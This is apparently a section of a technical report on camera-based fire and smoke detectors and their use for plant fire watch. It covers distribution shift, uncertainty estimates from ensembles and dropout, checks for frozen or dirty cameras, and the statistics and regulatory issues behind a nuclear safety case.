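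### Smoke detectors on unfamiliar images

The floodlit snow is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the images a system was trained or tested on and those it processes in use. Hamdan and colleagues measured the effect of such a shift by training networks on their own public collection of wildfire images and testing them on both that collection and another, FlameVision. The networks classified images as fire or no fire and did not draw boxes around the fires. The F1 score in the table is high only if a network has both high precision and few misses.

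| Network | Accuracy, own images | Accuracy, FlameVision | F1, own images | F1, FlameVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.0% | 82.3% | 94.9% | 63.0% |
| Swin Transformer | 94.6% | 82.1% | 94.5% | 61.2% |
| ResNet50 | 94.7% | 89.7% | 94.4% | 81.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.4% | 90.8% | 92.9% | 85.2% |
| HTE-ResNet50 (their own design) | 95.2% | 91.9% | 95.1% | 86.4% |

MobileNetV2 ranked last of the five models on familiar images but second on unfamiliar ones, so a buyer who saw only the first set of results would have ranked it too low. Swin and ResNet50 scored almost the same on the familiar images but differed by 20 points on the unfamiliar ones.

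The exact size of the drop is less certain than its direction. If F1 refers to the fire class, the two worst results are possible only if at most about a third of the test images showed fire. The paper describes FlameVision as mostly smoke images.

Results for detectors that draw boxes are similar. *Eyes on the Environment* (2025) trained the same detector, YOLOv8, on several fire collections and tested each version on the others. The version trained on D-Fire reached a precision of 93.2 percent on D-Fire's own test images but did poorly on the other collections. Another version scored below 50 percent on most measures when tested on collections other than its own. The images on which Sandireddy's two detectors ranked fire above non-fire so well also came from D-Fire, so those results may not hold at a new site. Lostanlen and colleagues got an F1 of only around 60 percent with a compact detector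 on their own collection, which covers 400 wildfires. Results with that collection were, however, more stable across datasets than results with older collections.

Tests that isolate night, fog or season for a smoke detector are hard to find, and the nearest figures come from road scenes. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, used a detector with a threshold meant to keep the share of missed objects below 20 percent. When they set the threshold on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night. A single threshold for all weathers missed 25 percent in fog. (Setting a separate threshold for each condition restores the target, at the cost of many more false boxes.)

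Training on difficult conditions helps. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), detectors trained only on clear pictures of drones did worse in artificial fog than detectors whose training included foggy pictures, and their results varied more with the fog's density. The same probably applies to smoke detection, although fog can resemble smoke as well as hide it, a problem that doesn't arise with drones.

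### Measuring disagreement between networks

One way to estimate a detector's ignorance is to train several versions of it and see whether they agree. Where the training images settled the question, the versions should give similar scores. Where the images left it open, each version has filled the gap in its own way. An ensemble works as follows:

1. Train several copies of the detector, often five, on the same labelled images. Start each from different random values and show it the images in a different order.
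2. Run every copy on the new frame and match up the boxes that overlap. If a copy draws no box there, count its score as zero.
3. Take the mean of the scores, *m*, as the ensemble's score.
4. Compute the variance of the scores around *m*. This is the disagreement.

If the scores can be read as probabilities, the total uncertainty about whether the box is real splits exactly into the two kinds:

*m*(1 − *m*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*

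Here *p* is the score from one copy. The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even if each copy is taken at its word, and the second is the disagreement. For the two invented frames, five copies might give these scores:

| Frame | Five scores | Mean | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey layer at dawn | 0.48, 0.52, 0.50, 0.49, 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.2498 | 0.0002 |
| Snow under floodlights | 0.95, 0.10, 0.85, 0.05, 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.112 | 0.138 |

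Both frames have the same mean and a total uncertainty of 0.25. Nearly all of the uncertainty is ambiguity in the frame with the grey layer, while more than half is disagreement in the frame with the snow. A system could therefore keep watching the grey layer and call a person to check the snow.

Running a single network repeatedly with dropout imitates an ensemble. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's internal values during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. The software normally turns it off after training. If it stays on, each run on the same frame uses a slightly different network and returns slightly different scores. Steps 2 to 4 are the same as for an ensemble. The method works only if the network was built with dropout layers. The runs also tend to differ less than separately trained networks do, because they share one set of learned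 values.

Five networks need five times the memory and computation of one. Twenty dropout runs need the memory of one network but twenty times the computation. Twenty runs may still be feasible on a small computer on a pole if the camera takes a picture only every ten seconds. If one run takes 0.4 seconds, twenty take eight seconds. On a solar-powered mast, power may be a tighter limit than time. With central processing, running five networks on every image would turn ALERTCalifornia's 10 million images a day into 50 million detector runs.

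Ayers, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) avoid the extra runs in *Query-Based Hard-Image Retrieval for Object Detection at Test Time*. They treat every box score, including those below the alarm threshold, as a probability and estimate how many mistakes the detector is likely to have made. In the earlier ridge-top frame, the column scored 0.62, which gives 0.38 expected false boxes above the threshold. The dust at 0.31 and the cloud at 0.04 add 0.35 expected misses. The method takes little computation, but they acknowledge that it fails when a detector is wrong with very high confidence.

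### When every network makes the same mistake

The models in an ensemble can also agree on a scene unlike any they were trained on. Suppose that none of the training images contained a cooling tower, and that nearly everything white, soft-edged and rising in them was smoke. All five copies may then score a steam plume at 0.95, with almost no disagreement to show that the scene is new. Missing a fire is a worse error for fire watch. If no copy has learned what burning solvent looks like, all five may draw no box, which leaves no scores to compare.

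Buying detectors from different suppliers doesn't necessarily solve this. Al Rashdan and colleagues point out that developers often train vision models on the same open-source collections, and that the overlap can't always be determined. Nuclear engineers call this a vulnerability to common cause failure, in which one flaw disables several supposedly independent safeguards together. The overlap can also inflate test results if a developer tests on images that were already in the training data.

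Ensembles can be badly overconfident even on ordinary photographs. Taylor and colleagues cite a test on COCO in which an ensemble gave ranges for an object's position that should have contained the true box 90 percent of the time but did so only 21 percent of the time. The test measured errors in location, not in whether an object was present, but it is a reason to check an ensemble's spread against labelled images before relying on it. High disagreement among its models is a good reason to call a person, but low disagreement is much weaker evidence that the detector is right.

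### A rescoring method for compact fire detectors

*Uncertainty-Aware Post-Detection Framework for Enhanced Fire and Smoke Detection* (Joshi, William and Joshi, 2025) applies dropout to detectors small enough for drones and security cameras. The method gives each of the detector's boxes a new score without changing the detector. It runs the detector with dropout switched on and records the score and its variance. It then measures the colour, edges and texture inside the box, because flame is usually a saturated red or orange, and real fire and smoke have softer edges than many false alarms. A very small network, with about 1,300 adjustable numbers, combines these five inputs into the new score. The system keeps boxes that score at least 0.5.

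Joshi and colleagues tested this on D-Fire, which has 21,527 images, 9,838 of them without fire or smoke, using two compact detectors.

| | YOLOv8n before | YOLOv8n after | YOLOv5n before | YOLOv5n after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of boxes | 0.712 | 0.845 | 0.703 | 0.840 |
| Share of objects found | 0.674 | 0.820 | 0.659 | 0.818 |
| Mean average precision | 0.625 | 0.651 | 0.609 | 0.641 |
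| Time per image (ms) | 12.8 | 20.2 | 14.2 | 23.1 |

Most of the improvement was on fire. For YOLOv5n, average precision on smoke fell slightly, from 0.70 to 0.68.

These would be large gains, but they are poor evidence that uncertainty estimates help. To save time, the installed version runs the detector only once. The paper's formula computes the variance from the differences between each run and the mean, and with a single run that difference is always zero. The small network therefore receives the same uncertainty value every time, although it was trained on estimates from five runs. Colour, edges and texture may account for the whole improvement. Joshi and colleagues didn't test the method with each input removed, which would have shown whether they do.

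Some of the figures are also inconsistent. For YOLOv8n after rescoring, the paper reports an average precision of 0.60 for fire and 0.78 for smoke. The mean of these is 0.69, but the table lists 0.651. Soft-NMS, a simple variant of duplicate removal, reached 0.657, so it isn't clear whether rescoring or Soft-NMS did better on this measure.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ in other environments and that a single run is less thorough than many. They measured processing times on a desktop graphics card, and a computer on a mast would be slower. The method may well be useful for filtering out false alarms, but its visual checks are unlikely to help with mist at dawn, which is pale and soft-edged like smoke.

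### Detectors that may reject an image

A detector could also decline to judge a frame. *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* proposed a general test for such detectors in 2023, in which they must either accept each image and return calibrated boxes or reject it and flag it for a person.

The basic version of the test subtracts each box's score from 1 to get an uncertainty, averages the three lowest uncertainties in the image, and rejects the image if the average is above a limit. Setting the limit properly would require unfamiliar images. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, who designed the test, instead used ordinary validation images with every labelled object blacked out.

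They then tested detectors of everyday objects and of road traffic on 45,000 new images of objects the detectors were trained to detect, on artificially degraded copies of those images, and on 110,000 images without any such objects. The averaged uncertainty was higher for an image without these objects than for one with them about 94 percent of the time for the everyday-object detectors and 97 percent for the traffic detectors. The rate was highest for images very unlike the training set, such as close-ups of house numbers, and fell to about 85 percent for ordinary photographs of unfamiliar objects.

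Accuracy fell much more. The table shows an error measure that combines misses, false boxes and badly placed boxes, from 0 (perfect) to 100 (worst). The last two columns show the calibration error that takes box position into account.

| Detector | Error, validation images | Error, new images | Error, degraded images | Calibration error, new | Calibration error, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
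| Faster R-CNN, everyday objects | 59.5 | 74.9 | 84.4 | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, road traffic | 54.3 | 73.1 | 83.0 | 9.5 | 7.2 |

On degraded traffic images, the calibration error fell while the detection error rose by ten points. Missed objects probably explain this, since they never receive a score. Taylor and colleagues report that the traffic detector missed 58 percent of the objects in the new images, while only 13 percent of the boxes it drew were wrong.

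The rejection rule can't be applied to fire watch unchanged. In a test with everyday objects, an image without any known object counts as one to reject, but nearly every frame from a fire camera contains no fire. A clear view of an empty hillside produces no confident box, so the rule would score it as highly uncertain and keep calling a person throughout the day. The blacked-out images would make this worse, because a fire picture with the fire removed shows what a working camera normally records.

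A fire camera therefore needs a check on the image that doesn't depend on finding anything in it. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, built one by adding a small branch to an ordinary detector. They damaged clean pictures in ways such as blur, noise and compression, and trained the branch to give similar outputs for different pictures with the same damage. The distance between a new image's output and the average output for clean pictures shows how degraded the image is. The system issues a warning when this distance exceeds a limit.

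The comparison detectors' confidence scores barely distinguished lightly degraded images from clean ones, with a ranking accuracy of about 53 percent, where chance is 50. The added branch reached 84 to 89 percent. On the most severely degraded images, confidence scores reached up to 78 percent and the branch 96 to 97 percent. The branch did less well on real weather, scoring 77 percent in dense fog on one collection of road scenes and 91 percent on another. Those figures rose to 82 and 97 percent when its training included artificial weather.

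Becker and colleagues stress that the distance doesn't predict whether the detector will make a mistake. A sharp picture of floodlit snow would pass the check, so the check doesn't replace an ensemble. If the warning limit lets through 99 percent of clean frames, a camera that takes a picture every ten seconds will still produce about 86 false warnings a day. Requiring several degraded frames in a row before warning would remove many of them.

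### Frozen frames, dirty lenses and late decisions

In some failures, the detector works correctly but receives the wrong picture. Few published studies have tested checks for these failures on fire cameras, so the case for using such checks rests mostly on how the failures work.

A camera or video encoder can freeze and keep sending its last picture. The detector then examines the same smoke-free picture every ten seconds and correctly finds no smoke in it, even if a fire has since started. Random sensor noise makes real exposures almost always differ, so software can flag a run of identical frames. But heavy compression may hide the noise, and a fault that replays a loop of old pictures would pass this test. The camera should also stamp each frame with a counter and the capture time, and the receiving software should check that both advance.

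Dirt builds up slowly on the lens, so comparing each frame with the previous one won't reveal it. Software can instead measure the contrast of fixed landmarks, such as a ridge line or a pipe rack, and compare it with stored pictures taken in similar light. Fog also lowers contrast, but it affects distant landmarks most and eventually clears, while dirt stays on the same part of the picture even when the camera turns. The detector is equally unreliable in both cases, so a person should take over, and if the cause is dirt, someone also needs to clean the lens.

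A parked forklift, new scaffolding or a growing branch can block part of the view while the rest stays sharp. A knock can also leave the camera pointing the wrong way. A check that each landmark is visible and in its expected position detects both problems, provided that the landmarks cover the whole monitored area.

Some fires are never in a camera's view. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) compared the locations of 817 California fires from 2024 with the positions of ALERTCalifornia's cameras. Only 49.8 percent started within 10 kilometres of a camera, and 92.8 percent within 32 kilometres. Both figures are upper limits on the share of fires detected, because every fire within a camera's radius is counted as detected.

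Delays are harder to notice because each score is still correct for its frame. Suppose a camera sends a frame every 10 seconds and the computer takes 12 seconds to process each one. After an hour, the computer is working on a frame that is ten minutes old, and the delay keeps growing. The number of processed frames would still look normal. Measuring each frame's age at the moment of decision would reveal the delay, but this requires synchronised clocks. Once a queue forms, the software should skip to the newest frame and record the ones it dropped.

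### A silent system and a quiet forest

If a system sends a message only when it detects fire, a working camera over a quiet forest and a camera without power look the same to the operator. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short message sent at fixed intervals even when there is nothing to report. For fire watch, it should include the latest frame's number, its capture time, the time of the decision and the results of the image checks. A timer at the receiving end raises a fault if the message is late. The timer can't be in the camera, because the failure that stops the camera may also stop the timer.

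The system has at least three states to report: a fire alarm, no alarm while detection is working, and detection that is not reliable. Treating the third as "no alarm" is most dangerous in a plant, where the camera may have replaced the only person watching. If the camera replaces a continuous fire watch, in which a person makes rounds every fifteen minutes, it would have to report a fault early enough for someone to get there within that time.

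A heartbeat signal doesn't show that the system would detect a fire. Feeding a stored smoke picture into the software each day tests the detector and the alarm line, but not the lens. Putting artificial smoke or a flame-coloured target in front of the camera tests everything from the lens to the alarm line. This is practical in a turbine hall but much harder on a ridge 20 kilometres away, where old footage from the same camera may be the best substitute.

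## Why probabilistic output complicates a safety case

A test fire shows that a camera system works on the day of the test. Before a plant can replace its human fire watch with the system, it also has to argue that the system will detect unplanned fires. Engineers call this a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions.

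Nobody can tell from a trained detector's design which fires it will miss, so its safety case has to rest on testing, and it takes hundreds of separate fires to show a low miss rate. This difficulty is more serious than the objection Al Rashdan and colleagues raise in their 2021 study of computer vision and nuclear safety rules, which is that nuclear safety systems are supposed to be deterministic and a detector that returns confidence scores doesn't sound deterministic. That objection could rule out a trained detector from the start, but as they state it, it is mostly mistaken, because a detector can return the same score every time it analyses the same picture.

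### The determinism argument

The argument in the 2021 study has five steps:

1. NRC reviewers check digital safety equipment against four design principles. One of them is deterministic behaviour, which means that the equipment is predictable and repeatable.
2. Deterministic equipment gives the same outputs for the same sequence of inputs, within a known time.
3. Vision models apply thresholds to probabilistic outputs, so a small change in the image or the design can change the result, especially if the model has memorised its training images.
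4. Training depends on random elements. Even when the same person uses the same machine, two training runs give different results.
5. The output of a vision model is therefore unpredictable and unrepeatable, which contradicts the requirement.

The public-comment draft of NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) defines a system as predictable if known relationships between its states and the required responses determine its output at any time, so that given input signals always produce the same output signals. It defines a system as repeatable if the output is the same whenever the input, the system's properties and the surrounding conditions are the same.

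Al Rashdan and colleagues say one possible reply is that a trained model could itself count as a known relationship between inputs and outputs, but they add that people can't understand this relationship and that it is "stochastic to some extent".

The study treats fire watch as a safety-related system, the category with the strictest rules, in order to bring out the gaps. Safety-related systems prevent core damage or a large release of radiation after an accident, and they must be deterministic. A real fire camera could instead fall under a graded approach, in which a plant assigns its software one of four integrity levels based on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Only the highest level is equivalent to a nuclear safety system, so even a sound argument based on determinism would not rule out every camera.

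The study proposes several remedies. Developers should use methods that limit overfitting, and should retrain the model on identical images to check that the results stay consistent, although how to do this is still a research question. Plants should keep a fixed set of test cases, with acceptance criteria set in advance, and use the results as a benchmark for later changes. Explainability methods, which show which parts of an image influenced the result, can reveal whether a detector is responding to the fire or to something beside it. The study also recommends stating a worst-case time to decision, so that operators know when to step in, and checking model files for corruption, which it describes as more likely than in ordinary control software because the models are so large.

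These are sensible precautions, but they address different problems. Limiting overfitting may make a detector more accurate, but two training runs will still differ. Checking for corrupted files protects repeatability but doesn't improve accuracy. The argument conflates four things: how a frozen detector behaves, what retraining changes, how sensitive a decision is to small changes in the image, and how often the detector is wrong. Separating them helps show which remedies answer the objection.

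### What a frozen detector repeats

A frozen detector, one whose internal values no longer change, always gives the same score for exactly the same image. Comparing that score with a threshold is as deterministic as comparing a temperature with a set point, even if the score is called a probability.

The same image can get slightly different scores on different runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, which may finish in a different order on each run. An image could score 0.4999998 on one run and 0.5000001 on the next, and with a threshold of 0.5, only the second would raise an alarm. Developers can fix the order of operations on a given machine, but this usually makes the software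 slower. Moving the software to a different processor may change the rounding again, so the plant should rerun the tests if it does this.

Some detectors can give different scores for the same image. A detector that keeps learning after installation can change its scores as its model changes, and Al Rashdan and colleagues would disable learning if new data could corrupt the model. Scores also vary between runs if developers leave dropout on to estimate uncertainty, but starting every run from the same stored random seed would make them repeatable.

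Determinism also covers response time. Most networks do the same amount of arithmetic whatever the image shows, so the time per frame hardly varies. Duplicate removal takes longer when there are many boxes, but developers can cap the number of boxes. Waiting for several frames usually adds more delay. The 2019 Idaho prototype analysed ten-second windows, each starting eight seconds after the one before. If the windows start at fixed times, a fire that appears just after one window starts has to burn for almost 18 seconds before it fills a whole window. That is slow, but it is a known limit, which is what the requirement calls for.

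### Retraining as a design change

Retraining produces a different model but does not change the detector already on the wall. The difficulty is in change control, the procedure by which a plant approves modifications.

A detector and its retrained version can each miss 10 of 200 test fires, a miss rate of 5 percent, without missing the same fires. The new version might detect four fires that the old one missed but miss four that the old one detected, including the only two cabinet fires in the test. A plant that relied on the old version to watch its electrical cabinets would then lose protection there, even though the overall miss rate had not changed.

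Al Rashdan and colleagues rightly treat retraining as a design change, which needs the same controls and approving authority as the original design. Test results for the old version therefore don't carry over. They also suggest teaching plant maintenance staff to retrain the detector when conditions change, such as during an outage with scaffolding and temporary equipment. The two recommendations are hard to combine, because if every retraining requires new acceptance tests, maintenance staff can't retrain the detector at short notice when, for example, a new crane arrives.

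### Sensitivity near the threshold

When a score is close to the threshold, a small change in the image can change the decision. Any device with a threshold has this sensitivity to small changes in its input, so a heat detector set to 57°C raises an alarm at 57.1°C but not at 56.9°C. Engineers can plan for this in a heat detector because temperature is its only input and a rise in temperature always brings it closer to an alarm.

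A vision model takes in millions of pixel values, and nobody can predict how much a given change to them will affect the score. Noise too faint for a person to notice may change it a lot. Al Rashdan and colleagues note that researchers have techniques for making such models produce false predictions, and want developers of sensitive applications to show that neither noisy nor deliberately altered images can make the model miss a fire.

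This sensitivity doesn't make the output less repeatable, because the altered image also gets the same score every time. But it conflicts with predictability if a reviewer must be able to follow the "known relationships" in the NRC's definition, so the determinism argument has some force here.

### Errors and determinism

A frozen detector that misses 5 percent of fires misses particular fires, rather than having a fresh 5 percent chance of missing each one. It will miss the same fires again whenever somebody replays the recordings. This repeatability can make an error worse, because if neither the fire nor the light changes much, the detector may also miss the fire in each of the next hundred frames.

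A fire detection model with fixed weights can give the same output every time it processes the same image, but reviewers can't work out from its design how it will respond to an untested image. Testing a heat detector at a few temperatures is enough because the same physics applies at the temperatures in between, but a vision model that is correct on two similar images may still be wrong on a third.

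Al Rashdan and colleagues come close to this view in their discussion of design verification. Reviewers often can't verify a deep network by reading the design, they write, and tests that treat it as a black box may not reveal a bias. Their example is a model trained on fire pictures that often include a firefighter, which may begin to classify firefighters as fire. The opposite error would be more dangerous. A model that has come to rely on firefighters could miss young fires, because no firefighter has arrived yet. (For this reason, the Idaho team considered it an advantage that firefighters appeared in both the fire and the no-fire data used to train the 2019 prototype.)

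### Ordinary fire detectors also make errors

One possible defence of the cameras is that no fire detector is perfect. When Al Rashdan and colleagues described the prototype in 2019, they pointed out that infrared and ultraviolet flame detectors give false alarms or miss fires, depending on their sensitivity setting, and that a portable smoke detector may respond late if it isn't in the path of the smoke.

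Safety engineers also calculate with failure probabilities all the time. Say that a smoke detector's electronics fail without anyone noticing at a rate *λ* of 2 per million hours, and that a technician tests the detector every *T* = 8,760 hours, or once a year. A failure is equally likely at any point between two tests, so on average the detector stays dead for half the interval. The chance that it is dead when a fire starts is about

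*λT* / 2 = 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.009

or 0.9 percent. If engineers accept that figure for electronics, it seems they could accept a measured miss rate for a vision model.

A hardware failure rate and a model's error rate describe different kinds of failure. Electronic parts fail randomly, at unpredictable times as they age, and a failure rate measured on thousands of parts is a good guide to how the next thousand will behave. A model's errors are systematic, meaning that a certain kind of scene causes them and only a change to the design removes them. Al Rashdan and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction for software in general, noting that its faults may come from design errors and don't follow the random behaviour that hardware reliability analysis assumes.

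Systematic errors still have a frequency, because nobody knows what kind of fire will come next. If the detector can't recognise 5 percent of the fires that start in one turbine hall, it will miss about 5 percent of them over the years. But that figure depends on the turbine hall as well as the detector. In a cable room where half the fires are of the unrecognisable kind, the same software will miss about half of them, even if it is working as designed. This change in the mix of fires, an example of distribution shift, means the turbine hall figure can't be relied on in the cable room.

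Replacing a dead smoke detector with an identical one restores the protection it gave, but replacing a camera's computer does not remove the vision model's blind spots if the new computer runs the same model.

A safety case doesn't require a detector that never makes errors, but that doesn't justify applying a miss rate measured at one site to another. Ordinary smoke detectors also have systematic failures. For example, a detector in a corner that smoke is slow to reach will respond late to every fire. But engineers understand how smoke moves and can write placement rules that avoid many of these failures. Similar rules for a vision model would have to list the scenes it can't handle, and those scenes are hard to identify.

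### Two detectors that miss the same fires

The usual remedy for unreliable equipment is to install a duplicate, which works well against random failures. With two of the smoke detectors above, both tested on the same day each year, the chance that both have failed when a fire starts is (*λT*)² / 3, or about 1 in 10,000. A single detector is 86 times more likely to have failed.

The benefit shrinks quickly if some failures affect both. If a tenth of the failures come from a shared cause, such as a power surge or a bad batch of parts, the chance that both fail rises to about 1 in 1,000, and shared causes account for more than 90 percent of that risk.

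Two vision models probably share far more than a tenth of their failures, because a fire that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Suppose nine fires in ten are easy, and each model misses 1 percent of those. The remaining fires are small or half hidden, and each model misses 41 percent of them. Overall, each model misses 5 percent. If the misses were independent, both models would miss 0.05², or 0.25 percent, of all fires. The actual figure is

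0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.0169

or 1.7 percent, nearly seven times as many. This holds even if the two models have no training images in common and their errors are unrelated among fires of the same difficulty. In general, the share of fires that both miss equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance in difficulty between fires.

Training both models on the same public images increases the overlap in the fires they miss. Al Rashdan and colleagues identify this practice as a source of common cause failure. In the extreme case, both models miss the same 5 percent of fires, so adding the second model does not improve detection.

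The miss rate also depends on how the system combines the two outputs. The 2021 study suggests using models with different architectures and datasets, and voting on or comparing their outputs before alerting the operator. If either model can raise the alarm alone, the pair in this example misses 1.7 percent of fires. If both have to agree, the pair misses every fire that either model misses, or 8.3 percent of fires. Requiring agreement would reduce false alarms, but the system would detect fewer fires than either model alone.

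Some of the study's proposals for making models or tests more independent look weak. A generative network could produce new training pictures that are guaranteed to be unique, but if it learned from the same public images, its pictures probably have the same gaps. Rotating existing pictures adds variety without adding any new kind of fire. Validating a model in two software packages can expose a programming error but not a gap in the training data.

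A different kind of sensor is more promising. Al Rashdan and colleagues mention adding a thermal camera, or having a person take over. A thermal camera measures heat, so the low contrast between pale smoke and a pale wall affects it much less. It still needs a clear view, which a smoke detector near the ceiling doesn't, and a parked forklift could block both cameras. Whatever the pairing, testers should run both devices on the same fires and count how many both miss, because separate miss rates don't show the overlap.

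### The NRC's position on numerical reliability goals

A low measured miss rate may not be enough to get a plant's camera approved for use in a safety system. Al Rashdan and colleagues report that the NRC, in the 2011 revision of its *Criteria for Use of Computers in Safety Systems of Nuclear Power Plants*, does not endorse numerical reliability goals as the sole means of meeting its reliability rules. The agency bases acceptance on deterministic criteria for hardware and software, though a reliability figure drawn from analysis, testing and operating experience can add confidence.

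"Deterministic" has a second meaning here. Deterministic criteria are requirements that a design either meets or fails, such as having a backup for any single failure, rather than estimates of how likely a failure is. A system could in principle meet many of these criteria even if its output varied at random, and repeatable output does not guarantee that a system meets them.

NRC staff had already taken this position on numerical goals, in almost the same words, in an earlier version of the guide. They were reviewing the 1993 edition of the engineering standard on which the guide is based.

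Al Rashdan and colleagues wrote before the NRC announced the guide's current revision, the fourth, in July 2023. That revision was still the latest on the NRC's list of guides in August 2025. The February 2023 draft of the revision doesn't mention numerical reliability goals. This probably isn't a change of policy, since its stated reasons for the revision concern other subjects, such as secure development and self-diagnostics. The regulation behind the guide still requires high functional reliability, in proportion to the importance of the safety function.

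The draft's new guidance on self-diagnostics could matter more to a camera system. Under this guidance, the timer that detects a frozen processor should be independent of that processor and should put the output into a predetermined safe state. For a fire camera, a safe state would have to include calling a person. The draft also states that self-diagnostics should not add complexity to the safety system. If the plant classed the camera as safety-related, five networks that check one another for unfamiliar scenes would be difficult to reconcile with that guidance.

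Probabilistic risk assessment is an established part of nuclear regulation. It estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident such as core damage. A comparison of four industries published by the NRC found that reliability data for certified equipment go directly into these assessments, which complement deterministic safety analysis rather than replace it. Software is harder to include. According to Al Rashdan and colleagues, the nuclear industry and NRC staff had not agreed by 2021 on how to model it, and there was no accepted method for measuring its reliability.

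In the same study, Al Rashdan and colleagues cite one number, the minimum 99 percent reliability that NRC-endorsed standards require for safety-related equipment in reactor protection systems. They doubt that figures such as the probability of failure on demand would help someone reviewing a fire camera, because the camera wouldn't shut down a reactor or start emergency cooling. That seems too dismissive, since missing a fire is the failure that matters most in fire watch, and they themselves recommend giving misses the most weight. A 99 percent target is also useful for estimating how much testing a reliability claim would need.

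### What 31 fire videos can show

Al Rashdan and colleagues tested the 2019 prototype on 62 videos, 31 with fire and 31 without. It missed none of the fire videos, which they reported as "0% missed positives", but this doesn't mean that the true miss rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the fires are independent, the chance of detecting all 31 is (1 − *p*)³¹. With a true miss rate of 5 percent, the prototype would still detect all 31 about one time in five.

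Statisticians usually report the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. For a 95 percent upper bound, they find the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)³¹ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/31) ≈ 0.092

The test therefore supports a claim that the prototype misses fewer than about 9 percent of fires like those in the videos. Dividing 3 by the number of fires gives a quick approximation, which is 9.7 percent here.

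The same formula gives the number of fires needed to support a stronger claim. The table lists the smallest number of independent fires that would bring the 95 percent upper bound to each miss rate or below.

| Miss rate to be shown | With no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Showing a miss rate of at most 0.1 percent would take 2,995 fires without a miss.

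A detector also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true miss rate is 0.5 percent, half the permitted maximum, it has only a 22 percent chance of detecting all 299 fires. At 0.1 percent, the chance is 74 percent. Testers should set the number of fires and permitted misses beforehand. If they keep adding fires after each miss until the result looks good enough, the bound no longer holds.

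These numbers apply to one frozen detector, one threshold and one set of conditions. One remedy in the 2021 study is to train a separate model for each of a plant's operating modes. A plant with four modes would need 299 test fires for each, or 1,196 in total, to show a miss rate under 1 percent in every mode, and few plants could stage that many.

### The 8 percent false positive figure

The paper on the prototype also reports 8 percent false positives. According to its results table, this is the share of videos without fire that the system classified as fire. However, there were 31 such videos, and no whole number of them gives 8 percent. Two false alarms would be 6 percent and three would be 10 percent.

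The team tested a simpler method, based on colour alone, on the same videos, and those results do fit. That method detected 61 percent of the fire videos, which is 19 of 31. The team may have calculated the prototype's 8 percent false alarm rate by dividing by all 62 videos, since five errors among 62 rounds to 8 percent. In that case, the prototype raised false alarms on 16 percent of the videos without fire. Alternatively, some videos may have dropped out of the test, as two of 25 is exactly 8 percent. The paper doesn't give the counts, so it's unclear whether the prototype raised two false alarms or five.

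Even two false alarms in 31 videos would give a 95 percent upper bound of 19 percent on the false alarm rate per video. That rate also can't be converted into false alarms per day, because the videos in the two source collections ranged from about 5 seconds to 15 minutes. The system classified 15 percent of the ten-second windows without fire as fire.

### Near-duplicate frames

The calculation for 31 fires assumes that each fire is a separate piece of evidence. Al Rashdan and colleagues found that many of the 81 videos in one source, the emergency footage collection FiSmo, showed similar or identical scenes, including the same pipework from similar angles. They added videos from Yahoo's Flickr collection for variety and selected the final 62 by hand. If the 31 fire videos still showed only 20 separate fires, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 14 percent instead of 9 percent.

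Counting frames makes this much worse. A tester who takes 30 frames from each of ten fires has 300 pictures, and if the detector misses none of them, the formula gives an upper bound of just under 1 percent. But consecutive frames of one fire are nearly the same picture, so a detector that recognises the first will probably recognise the other 29. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

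*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of frames, *m* is the number of frames per fire, and *r* is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same fire. With *r* = 0.8, the 300 frames are worth about 12 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 21 percent. When all 300 results are correct, the data can't reveal *r*, so the cautious choice is to count ten fires, which gives 26 percent. (The same care applies to a conformal threshold, whose guarantee comes from held-out fire images.)

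The test data may also have overlapped with the training data. Al Rashdan and colleagues describe the two as completely independent, but the training data came from YouTube, and FiSmo also includes YouTube videos. There is no evidence that any video was in both, but an overlap is hard to rule out because the training videos are available only as numbers that Google produced by processing them.

Choosing the prototype's 300-pixel minimum required real footage, and the training set had none. If the team used the 62 test videos, the clean result partly reflects settings chosen to suit those videos. A stronger test would fix every setting beforehand and use fires from sites nobody had looked at during development.

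A safety case needs tests on deliberately difficult cases as well as on random samples. The 2021 study lists conditions that a plant camera should withstand, including low light, vibration, humidity, water spray and people bumping into it. Testers can also look for fires that the detector is likely to miss, such as flames of an unusual colour. These tests are better than a random sample at finding systematic errors, but they can't provide a miss rate because the testers chose the cases for their difficulty.

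### What other safety standards require

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems outside the nuclear industry. It sets four safety integrity levels. A protective function needed no more than once a year must fail on fewer than one demand in 10 at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, one in 1,000 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 4. Engineers use failure rates to calculate the contribution of random hardware failures, but for systematic failures the standard prescribes development and testing methods, which become stricter at higher levels.

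A vision model fits neither of the two well. A hardware calculation leaves out its misses because they are systematic, and the prescribed software methods depend on developers being able to write down what the program should do and check the code against it. The 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence only as a way to correct faults, and marks it as not recommended from level 2 upwards. That entry predates modern vision models and concerns a different use, so it is a poor reason to accept or reject a fire detector.

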